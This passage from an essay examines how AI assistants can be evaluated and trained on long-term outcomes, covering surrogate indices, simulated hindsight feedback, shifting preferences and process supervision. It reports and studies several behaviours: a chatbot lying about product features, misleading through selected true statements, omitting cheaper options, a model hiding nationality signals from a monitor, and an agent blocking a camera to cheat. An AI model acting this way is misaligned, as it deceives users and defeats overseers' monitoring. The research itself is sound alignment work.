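*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had worked with AI for 10 to 15 minutes then gave up sooner and did worse on tasks without it. The trials do not show whether such effects build up with daily use or wear off overnight. Suh and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, in which quick gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. A hospital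 that measured only how well its specialists did with the AI would have missed this loss.

### How much of this concerns misjudged values

Few of these studies can show whether a bad outcome came from a factual mistake, a value-inference error or bad luck.

| Evidence | Time covered | Later result | Does it involve value inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 5 days | No data on outcomes | Partly: training treated approval as a sign of what users wanted |
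| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation | Harm: some users regretted what they had done | Yes, for messages that did not reflect the sender's values |
| *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* | 2 weeks | Trust mostly fell | Possibly, but mixed with factual errors |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | No lasting gain or harm compared with the control group | Only indirectly, through personalisation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Small harm to social satisfaction | Not measured |
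| *Tailored to you* | Several sessions | No extra regret | Possibly, through regret about decisions |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 4 weeks | Less loneliness without AI | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | No direct link, small indirect harm | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Months | No loss of skill | No |

The regretted messages are most like the mortgage example. The wording may have been fine, but the senders felt that it wasn't them. Claude may still have guessed correctly what they wanted at the time, because some had asked for a complete script and changed their minds after sending it.

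The British trial of personal advice came close to testing value inference. GPT-4o received personal details about half of the people who discussed a problem, along with their answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the people whose details it received had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. The model may have understood better what these people cared about, or it may just have given more practical suggestions, since the details also included facts such as their age.

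No assistant in these studies made a lasting choice on a principal's behalf. People asked for advice or company and then decided for themselves what to do. They could reject a suggestion that felt wrong, whereas a borrower who lets an assistant apply for a loan doesn't get that chance.

Researchers can study later effects with long trials. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month randomised trial of AI agents that encourage exercise, with a three-month phase to see what lasted after the support ended. But *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research methods, warns that people drop out of long studies and may behave differently because they know someone is watching. Researchers can instead simulate later outcomes, including the outcomes of financial advice, but simulated people may not react as real people would.

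Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Luettgau and colleagues published results in November 2025 on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. A three-year study might also have few participants left by the end. If the Character.AI survey kept losing 63% of its participants every year, about 60 of the original 1,182 would remain after three years.

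## Predicting late outcomes from early signs

A developer who can't wait three years for a study to finish can try to predict its result from what happens in the first few weeks. Cancer researchers do this when they use tumour size to judge whether a drug will help patients live longer. Statisticians call an early proxy like this a surrogate.

A developer who wants to predict how a new kind of loan will turn out needs a proxy that responds to the loan in the same way as the outcome does. Correlation with the outcome isn't enough. Households that own a lawnmower probably miss fewer mortgage payments than households that don't, but giving someone a lawnmower won't help them pay.

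### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for proxies in medical trials. If a treatment has no effect on the proxy, researchers should be able to conclude that it has no effect on the outcome either. He expressed this as a condition on probabilities. If A is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the late outcome, then

Y ⊥ A | S

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, once we know the proxy, knowing which treatment a person received doesn't help us predict the outcome.

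*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) gives three requirements that together guarantee this. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the proxy. Nothing unmeasured may influence both the treatment and the outcome, or both the proxy and the outcome.

The last requirement is easy to overlook because a randomised trial doesn't guarantee it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service. Subscribers with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also less likely to cancel next year. An analyst who ignores free time will think that watching more keeps people subscribed, and will overestimate the benefit of any change that increases viewing. The prediction can even have the wrong sign, which statisticians call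 the surrogate paradox. For example, if a change makes loyal subscribers watch far more but slightly annoys the few who were about to leave, total viewing and cancellations can both rise.

### The surrogate index

It is hard to find one early measure that captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. Let S now stand for all the early results together, such as a household's payments, savings and overdrafts in the first six months, and let X stand for what was known beforehand, such as its income. The first step uses past cases, for which the late outcome is already known, to learn the average outcome for each combination of the two:

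μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The second step applies it to an experiment in which some households get the new loan (A = 1) and others the usual one (A = 0). Nobody knows their late outcomes yet, so the researcher fills in the index for each household and compares the averages. If chance alone decides who gets which loan, the estimated effect is

E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0]

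This equals the true average effect on the late outcome if three assumptions hold. Hung and Chen (2026) state them in symbols in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*.

Unconfoundedness, A ⊥ (Y(a), S(a)) | X, requires that among households with the same background X, the choice of loan A is unrelated to Y(a) and S(a). These are the results a household would have with loan a. A developer can ensure this by assigning loans at random.

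The surrogacy condition, A ⊥ Y | S, X, adds background information to Prentice's condition. It requires that two households with the same income and the same first six months have the same chance of falling behind later, even if their loans differ.

Comparability is the assumption that the relation between early and late results in the past data still holds in the new experiment. It is written G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G records which of the two datasets a household belongs to. The assumption would have failed for American lenders in 2006, because their records came from years when house prices were rising.

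Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California that researchers had followed for nine years. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the whole period. The standard error was 35% smaller than when using the actual nine-year outcomes, which would have needed about 2.4 times as many participants to give the same precision. The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out the variation in later employment that early employment doesn't predict. But the smaller standard error is correct only if the method's assumptions are true, because it doesn't include any uncertainty about them.

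### When the harm bypasses the proxy

The mortgage example shows how surrogacy can fail. Take a steeper version of it, with invented figures. In past data, 3% of households that spent 20% of their income on the mortgage later fell into arrears, compared with 6% of those that spent 30%. In a new experiment, households with a steady loan pay 30% of their income, and households with a low introductory rate pay 20%. The index is therefore 6% for the steady loan and 3% for the introductory one, and the estimated effect of the introductory rate is

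3% − 6% = −3 percentage points

In month 37 the payment rises to 40% of income, and 9% of these households fall into arrears. The true effect is an increase of 3 percentage points (9% − 6%). The developer expected 300 fewer households in arrears per 10,000, but there are 300 more.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this, and a larger experiment makes it worse by producing a narrower margin of error around the wrong answer. Hung and Chen explain that the data can't reveal the problem because no household has a record of both its loan in the experiment and its late outcome. Late outcomes appear only in the past data, which don't include the new loan, so neither dataset can show an effect that bypasses the early results. Hung and Chen propose correcting for some hidden causes by using other measurements related to them, such as old test scores as a sign of ability. Their method still assumes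 that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early results.

In this case the developer can simply add the payment due in month 37 to the index, because it is in the contract from the first day. This requires past data that include some loans with similar increases. But the fix works because we already know where the harm comes from.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that the extra heartbeats some people have after a heart attack can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and to doctors in the 1980s it seemed reasonable to expect these drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with patients whose extra beats a drug had already been shown to suppress, so the early sign was good for every patient. Researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when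 too many patients died. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The difference is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients.

Most of the extra deaths were from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have given a warning either. The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people. Nobody could have added the missing path to an index in advance, although one can do so with the payment in month 37. The harm was discovered because the trial counted deaths.

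### How often early results are right

One disastrous trial doesn't show that proxies usually fail, and technology companies have much more experience with them. They run thousands of experiments a year, most lasting a few weeks, but they care about what customers will do months later.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed 200 Netflix experiments covering 1,098 versions of its recommendation software. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the result at 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on these predictions, 79% were clear improvements and none were clearly harmful.

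The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The late outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including the first 14, which make up more than a fifth of the period. And the index missed 35% of the real improvements. Netflix can tolerate those misses because shorter tests let it run more tests. About 53% more tests would make up for the misses, and running tests for two weeks instead of two months could allow up to four times as many, but extra attempts would not help a household choosing a mortgage.

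*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that early and late effects seldom have opposite signs, and suspected that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft searched its own experiments and found none in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction. Effects often change in size, however. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%.

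The participants did name three situations in which reversals are more common. One is aggressive charging in games, which brings in money until the players leave. Another is pricing, where early bookings can give a misleading picture of later ones. The third is any change to the quality or relevance of what people see, and most of the workshop's examples are of this kind:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
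|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts for one group with fewer penalties for clickbait and similar content | More activity after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after 3 weeks | More watch time after 3 months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
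| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent rewording searches | People came back less often |

Reversals may be rare across all experiments but common among the ones that matter for value inference. In each of these cases, people's immediate behaviour was a poor guide to what they wanted from the service. Someone clicks on misleading headlines and, after enough of them, stops visiting the site. An assistant that mistakes a borrower's relief at a low payment for a considered preference makes much the same error.

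The experts also have less evidence for their view than one would expect from the number of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues concede that few systematic records of how effects develop over time are public. Platforms tend to stop an experiment early if it is going badly, so they know more about how good changes develop than about how bad ones do. The workshop also concluded that checking an index requires at least some long experiments. For a loan that changes in month 37, such an experiment would take more than three years, although a lender with old records could use those instead.

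The formal assumptions can fail even on a platform with plenty of data. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found signs that both surrogacy and comparability were violated in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. One reason is that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early results are measured. The paper proposes finding past experiments whose effects developed similarly in the first 20 days and using them to predict the effect on day 55. This avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires many finished experiments, which would take a developer of financial assistants decades to accumulate if each one lasted three years.

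The companies also chose outcomes that matter to them. They measure whether people keep using a service and how much money it makes, which overlaps with what users value but isn't the same. The mortgage borrower would count as a satisfied customer for 36 months, and perhaps longer if no other lender would accept them. An index trained to predict retention could do so perfectly without showing whether people were glad they had stayed.

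### When an assistant aims at the proxy

A proxy index becomes less reliable when a developer trains an assistant to improve it instead of only using it to predict. The index describes how early and late results were related in the past, when nobody was trying to change the early results. An assistant trained to improve them will find whatever changes them most easily, including things that don't affect the late outcome or that make it worse.

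A workshop participant described a hypothetical case in which people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that wants more activity on day 60 starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but only because of the notification, so it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did before.

An index can pass a careful check and then fail, as the mortgage example shows. Using the same invented figures, suppose that 5% of the households in a test group have the loan with the low introductory rate. For these households the index predicts 3% arrears when the true rate is 9%, an error of 6 points. The average error over the whole group is only 0.3 points, which few developers would worry about. If they then train the assistant to choose the loan with the best index, it picks the introductory rate for almost everybody, and the average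 error rises to about 6 points. Choosing the option with the best score is enough to cause this, even if the assistant deceives no one and doesn't know the index is flawed, because the options with the best scores include those that the index overrates most.

Optimising for an index can still work much better than optimising for a cruder measure. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments at *The Boston Globe*, with about 45,000 and 95,000 digital subscribers, to decide who should get a discount. One discount cut the price from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks, costing the newspaper about $15.50 per subscriber. A subscriber who would otherwise have cancelled at once brings in about $1,080 over three years at full price, so the discount pays for itself if it keeps one extra subscriber in 70. Over six months, that subscriber brings in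 only about $180, so the discount has to keep one in 12 to pay for itself in that time. A policy that maximises early revenue will therefore offer too few discounts.

Yang and colleagues instead used six months of payments and reading habits to build an index that predicts three-year revenue. A policy based on this index did about as well as one based on actual long-term results, while a policy based on early revenue did not detectably beat what the newspaper was already doing. They estimate that their approach was worth $4 million to $5 million over three years. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison with actual results had little statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

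The newspaper was choosing among a handful of emails and discounts, none of which could have very surprising effects. An assistant that can search every loan on the market has many more chances to pick one that looks good early and turns out badly. Yang and colleagues also kept giving some subscribers randomly chosen offers, to notice if the old pattern stopped holding. Random assignment is harder to justify for mortgages, unless the borrower would be content with any of the loans that might be chosen.

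### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Some outcomes come so late that there are no past cases to learn from. For example, nobody has followed an AI assistant's financial advice from age 22 until retirement. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen if people did.

Researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and ask a language model for advice on spending and investing. They also created 1,000 imaginary people, who each start at 22 with no savings. For each year of an imaginary person's life, the simulation takes a request from a surveyed adult of similar age, income and employment, replaces its numbers with the imaginary person's, and sends it to GPT-5.2. A second model turns the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then draws that year's pay, job losses and investment returns at random, using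 American data.

The advice was mostly sensible. Almost everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. It put most risky investments into broad funds and reduced the share in stocks after age 45. But when people lost their jobs, their spending fell by about half, roughly as much as their income, even if they had savings. Two other models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

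A developer could find out in a few days that the advice handles job loss badly, without anyone losing a job. But to say whether a lifetime went well, the simulation needs a measure of what people want. The benchmark that Choukhmane and colleagues use is a standard one in economics. Leaving aside the chance of dying early, a person's well-being is the sum over all years t of

βᵗ × c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

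where c is spending in that year, β is patience and γ is dislike of risk. Nothing else counts, so a person who would rather own a home than have a slightly larger income gets no credit for it. The simulation leaves out decisions about housing, insurance and debt altogether.

The researchers then asked which values of β and γ would make the model's advice best. The best γ was 5.2, a fairly ordinary degree of caution. Someone with that value would accept a certain $58,000 a year in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. The best β was 1.044, which is very strange, since most economists assume a value slightly below 1. At 1.044, satisfaction counts 4.4% more for every year it is delayed, so satisfaction 40 years away counts 5.6 times as much as the same amount now.

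This could be a value-inference error, since the model may be advising people to save far more than they would want to on reflection. It could also be good advice for people who want to leave money to their children, although hardly any respondents mentioned this. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the advice protects people from their tendency to save too little. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, because they differ only in what the person wants.

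When the researchers wrote a more detailed request themselves, β was 0.99. They gave the model fuller information about the client's finances, but they also told it that the client did not care about wealth after death. So part of the improvement may come from telling the model which values to assume and then judging its advice by those values.

The simulation also gave different results for women and men, and these differences are hard to judge. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request instead of "I am a man", the model recommended putting about half a percentage point less into risky investments. This may reflect a reasonable inference about the person's attitude to risk, or a stereotype. Requests written by women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than requests written by men, mostly because women and men wrote different requests. But less wealth isn't a worse outcome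 for someone who wanted a safer investment. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane told Vereckey that there is no clear benchmark for how advice should vary between people.

The results also depend on the assumptions that people follow the model's recommendations every year for nearly 70 years and that future investment returns resemble past ones. Researchers can test those assumptions by changing them and rerunning the simulation. They can also vary β and γ, but this only shows how the verdict depends on a person's values, and somebody still has to ask the person what those values are. If a developer used the simulated outcomes to train an assistant, any mistake in the assumed values would affect the training too.

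## Training assistants on judgements made in hindsight

Developers can also use simulated outcomes to collect the judgements they train an assistant on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a preference model, which learns from people's comparisons how to score an assistant's answers. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

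P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 3 points means about 95%.

These comparisons are normally immediate ratings, which OpenAI partly blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Waiting for the real consequences yields sparse and noisy feedback when the results are distant. *Position* warns that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to get round this by simulating the consequences and then asking for the judgement.

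### Rating an answer after seeing the outcome

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the customer can't. If none of the three models has 8K, a chatbot that claims one does will probably get a better immediate rating than one that tells the truth.

In hindsight simulation, the customer first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K. An evaluator, either a person or another model, judges the chatbot's help only after this simulation.

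Let s be the state of the world, including the television's true resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. θ stands for what the customer cares about. EU(s, z, θ) is the utility the customer can expect from then on, and it depends on z because people act on what they believe. Liang and colleagues compare two averages of this quantity:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z, θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

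hindsight value = average of EU(s, z, θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the customer's belief about the world, and P is the simulator's belief given the information w that the developer supplies. The chatbot's answer changes z and therefore b, but it doesn't change P as long as the developer leaves the conversation out of w.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and the simulator sets the chance that it does at 10%. If the chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest chatbot would have led the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The false claim therefore raises the immediate rating but lowers the hindsight rating. The simulator may be wrong about the television, but its error doesn't depend on what the chatbot says,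 so the chatbot can't improve its hindsight rating by raising false hopes.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error in comparing two assistants shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each month of delay multiplies the weight of utility by γ, a simulation of n months leaves out at most a fraction γⁿ of the utility at stake. With γ = 0.99, a 36-month simulation leaves out up to 70%. In the mortgage example, the loan looks good only during those 36 months.

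### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the service. In the shopping tests, true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the item they bought lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

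In one set of runs, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the hindsight. Training with hindsight on shopping alone also made Llama-3-8B less likely to make things up in unrelated tests.

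The researchers then recruited 200 people for 10 shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

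| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they saw the results. This is good evidence that people can miss an assistant's faults when they rate it immediately, and that training can remove those faults. But the later ratings still came within minutes, since half the participants finished the study in under five. Participants also received their requirements from the study, so the assistant had no values to infer. The worse assistant failed by making false statements about products, which anyone could have caught by checking a specification sheet.

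To check the model that stood in for human judges, the researchers asked 30 people about each of 10 scenarios. The model agreed with the majority on all 10. But 10 scenarios is a small sample, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all 10 about once in 20 tries.

Later work gives more reason for caution about simulated people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who role-played airline and shop customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, overrated the service by 18% of the scale. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as models improve, but Zhou and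 colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably imitate users better, except within the GPT series. However, this finding is about imitating customers, and more capable models could still be better at predicting what happens to a loan.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence for looking at outcomes. It uses the same utility measure to study how assistants mislead customers. After RLHF, the most harmful technique was paltering, which means misleading someone with selected true statements. The loss of utility associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89. A fact-checker who checked each of the assistant's statements would find no errors, even though the customer would end up with the wrong product.

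Some researchers use "hindsight" more narrowly. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a model scores each of an agent's actions by how much it helped with later progress on the task. On a simulated shopping site, this raised the agent's success rate from 56.8% to 71.4%. As in the 200-person study, the task specifies what to buy, so the results don't show whether hindsight helps when the assistant has misjudged what someone wants.

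### When the simulation leaves out what matters

Both formulas above use the same θ. Hindsight replaces the customer's beliefs about the world with the simulator's, but someone still has to supply the values. If the principal does the rating, hindsight simulation could in principle correct the assistant's mistakes about what the principal values. A borrower who sees a simulated month 50 in which they have lost the house can object, even if the assistant didn't know how much they cared about it.

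This only works if the simulation includes the house. If the assistant takes the request to be about monthly costs and its own model also runs the simulation, it might forecast only monthly costs. The borrower would then approve the loan for the same reason as before. A surrogate index fails in much the same way when a harm arises by a route that doesn't affect the early results.

If a model plays the borrower, θ is also a guess. Liang and colleagues recognise that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people, and suggest building personalised models of users. But that requires developers to infer each person's values, which is the step that went wrong originally. Keeping the simulator separate from the assistant's answer doesn't solve this problem. It prevents the assistant from swaying the forecast, but the assistant can still learn to recommend loans whose drawbacks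 the simulator misses.

In a similar example from the paper, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with simulated hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The simulation used in training had revealed only whether the chosen item was suitable, so this customer would have seemed satisfied. So would the borrower whose assistant dropped the credit union's offer. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator gets full information, but doing this for mortgages would require someone to find out what all the other offers were.

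Comparing single simulated futures can also understate rare disasters. Suppose a risky loan leaves the borrower better off than a steady one in 95% of simulated futures, because they switch loans in time, but they lose the house in the other 5%. If evaluators see one future for each loan, they prefer the risky loan in 95% of comparisons, and the formula for RLHF gives it a score that is higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The difference would be the same if the borrower lost only $50 in the other 5% of futures, because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much. Evaluators could take the size of the loss into account if they saw the whole range of futures for each loan.

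### Luck and memory

Even a real outcome is an imperfect guide to whether the advice was good. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to judge a decision about a heart operation. The patient was 55, and the operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if only survivors can expect to reach 70, he would live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation, compared with 10 without it. Some participants read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed.

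On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated a physician's decision to operate 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists call this difference outcome bias. People who said that outcomes should not affect such judgements still showed it, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

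Considering outcomes can be reasonable. Participants in this study knew the odds, but a borrower usually doesn't know how risky a loan was and can learn something about the risk from a bad result. But an assistant trained on such ratings could become too cautious if people punish bad luck more than they reward good luck. Simulation helps here because a developer can run the same advice through many possible futures, while a real borrower experiences only one. Using a model as the judge may not remove the bias. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), one known fault of such judges is that they may overlook errors in reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct.

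Memory is also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate afterwards how well one had foreseen an outcome. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* cites studies that found this bias in areas as different as medical diagnosis and consumer satisfaction. The bias doesn't affect every kind of judgement equally. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcomes than they had been, but afterwards rated the outcomes as less foreseeable than they had beforehand.

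Hindsight can be unreliable for identifying value-inference errors because people may misremember what they wanted. A borrower who has lost a house may sincerely say that they would never have accepted the risk, even if they accepted it happily at the time. A developer who relied on that answer would correct a mistake that the assistant hadn't made.

### People whose values have changed

The borrower may also remember correctly but now want something else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food and tells it to ignore her earlier instruction. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should obey. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier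 to soothe her worries about her health than to keep her on a diet. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

Carroll and colleagues write θₜ for everything that affects a person's judgement at step t, including values, beliefs and mood. R_θ is the score that someone in state θ gives to a step. Training then depends on whose scores the developer adds up:

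| Who judges each step | Total score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the time | Sum of R_θₜ | The assistant may gain by changing the person |
| The person at the end, H | Sum of R_θ_H | Any influence counts as good if the person finally approves |
| The person at the start | Sum of R_θ₀ | The assistant holds people to values they have outgrown |

In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present values, and each later one scores 100 by his new values. If Bob judges each exposure as it happens, the total score is positive from the third exposure onwards. If he judges them all at the end, the first also scores 100, so the total is positive from the start. Carroll and colleagues say that such retrospective judgement gives an assistant "carte blanche" to influence people. Similarly,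 an assistant that spent three years persuading a borrower that owning a home is a burden might get a good hindsight rating from that borrower just after they lost their home.

Hindsight simulation avoids part of this problem because the person judges the future by their current values. For example, a 25-year-old who looks at a simulated retirement will judge it by what they want at 25. This brings the method closer to the last row of the table.

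Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule lets an assistant act only if every version of the person, including versions they might become, would be at least as happy with the result as with no assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant could only do nothing under that rule.

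Some changes in people's preferences should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests following people's later preferences if they worked out what they wanted while making decisions, but not necessarily in other cases. A borrower who has had a child since signing may have good reasons to care more about the house, but a rating alone wouldn't show those reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes asking whether a person looking back from a chosen time T supports the path they have taken, and acknowledges that the answer depends on T. The borrower would approve of the mortgage in month 30 but might condemn it in month 50. The paper mentions requiring approval over a longer period as an alternative.

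### Judging the plan instead of its results

Developers can instead judge how an assistant works rather than how things turn out. Training on final results is called outcome supervision, and training on each step is called process supervision. In mathematics, for example, a developer can reward the correct answer or each valid line of working. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Process rewards do show this, but they usually come from a trained model that can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an assistant may then learn to write steps that merely look plausible.

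Developers can also apply process supervision inside a simulation. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) scores a model's interviews on skills such as assessment, communication and record-keeping, not on whether patients later recover. The researchers repeated the scoring with another company's model in case the first scoring model favoured models from its own family.

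Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a reason to avoid training on distant outcomes even when they are available. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in situation s chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

This encourages early steps that make later evaluations come out well, including steps that mislead the evaluator. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

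r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer can see would be useful.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little money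 she had left. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with the new method got the same rewards for each step but did not learn to signal nationality this way.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement of the first step with a simulated outcome. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and counted the result as approval. The hidden signal came back. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback, and for future superhuman systems they prefer an overseer's foresight, combined with other methods against flattery. They do not recommend their method for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and patch. The method also doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, so it would not have prevented the chatbot's false claim about the television, which was a single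 answer.

The method also rules out some good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for process supervision to preserve the best outcome: no action that leads to a worse outcome may get or tie for the highest process score. Overseers who don't foresee a harm can't meet this condition. Doctors in the 1980s, for example, would have approved of the heart-rhythm drugs that turned out to kill patients. The mortgage is easier, since an overseer who reads the contract can foresee what will happen in month 37.

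Overseers are also expensive, so developers would like to train a model to do the overseeing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a simple grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. There was no cheating with either a perfect overseer or Heath's best learned overseer, but the agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time with the perfect one and only 11.9% of the time with the learned one. The training was very short, so the agent with the learned overseer may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

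For an assistant that answers one question about a loan, the bigger danger is probably that nobody finds out how the loan turned out. But if an assistant manages a borrower's finances for years and its reward depends on a rating in month 60, it could learn to withhold rival offers in month 10, because a borrower who has seen nothing better will rate it more highly. An overseer who judged the assistant's actions in month 10 separately would have no reason to approve of that. The overseer could still study how other borrowers' loans turned out and use those results to judge the assistant's next recommendation. But if the same assistant had recommended those loans, their results would again affect its rewards, and the overseer would have to check that it hadn't learned to make them look good.

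## Setting up lagging indicators for delegated choices

An overseer can learn from earlier loans only if somebody started keeping records when the borrowers signed. Surgeons already keep such records for artificial hips through the National Joint Registry, which began in England and Wales in 2003. The registry records which model each patient receives and any operation to replace it, even years later at another hospital. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide after the registry's figures showed that 12–13% of them needed replacing within five years. British guidance at the time set a limit of 10% in ten years.

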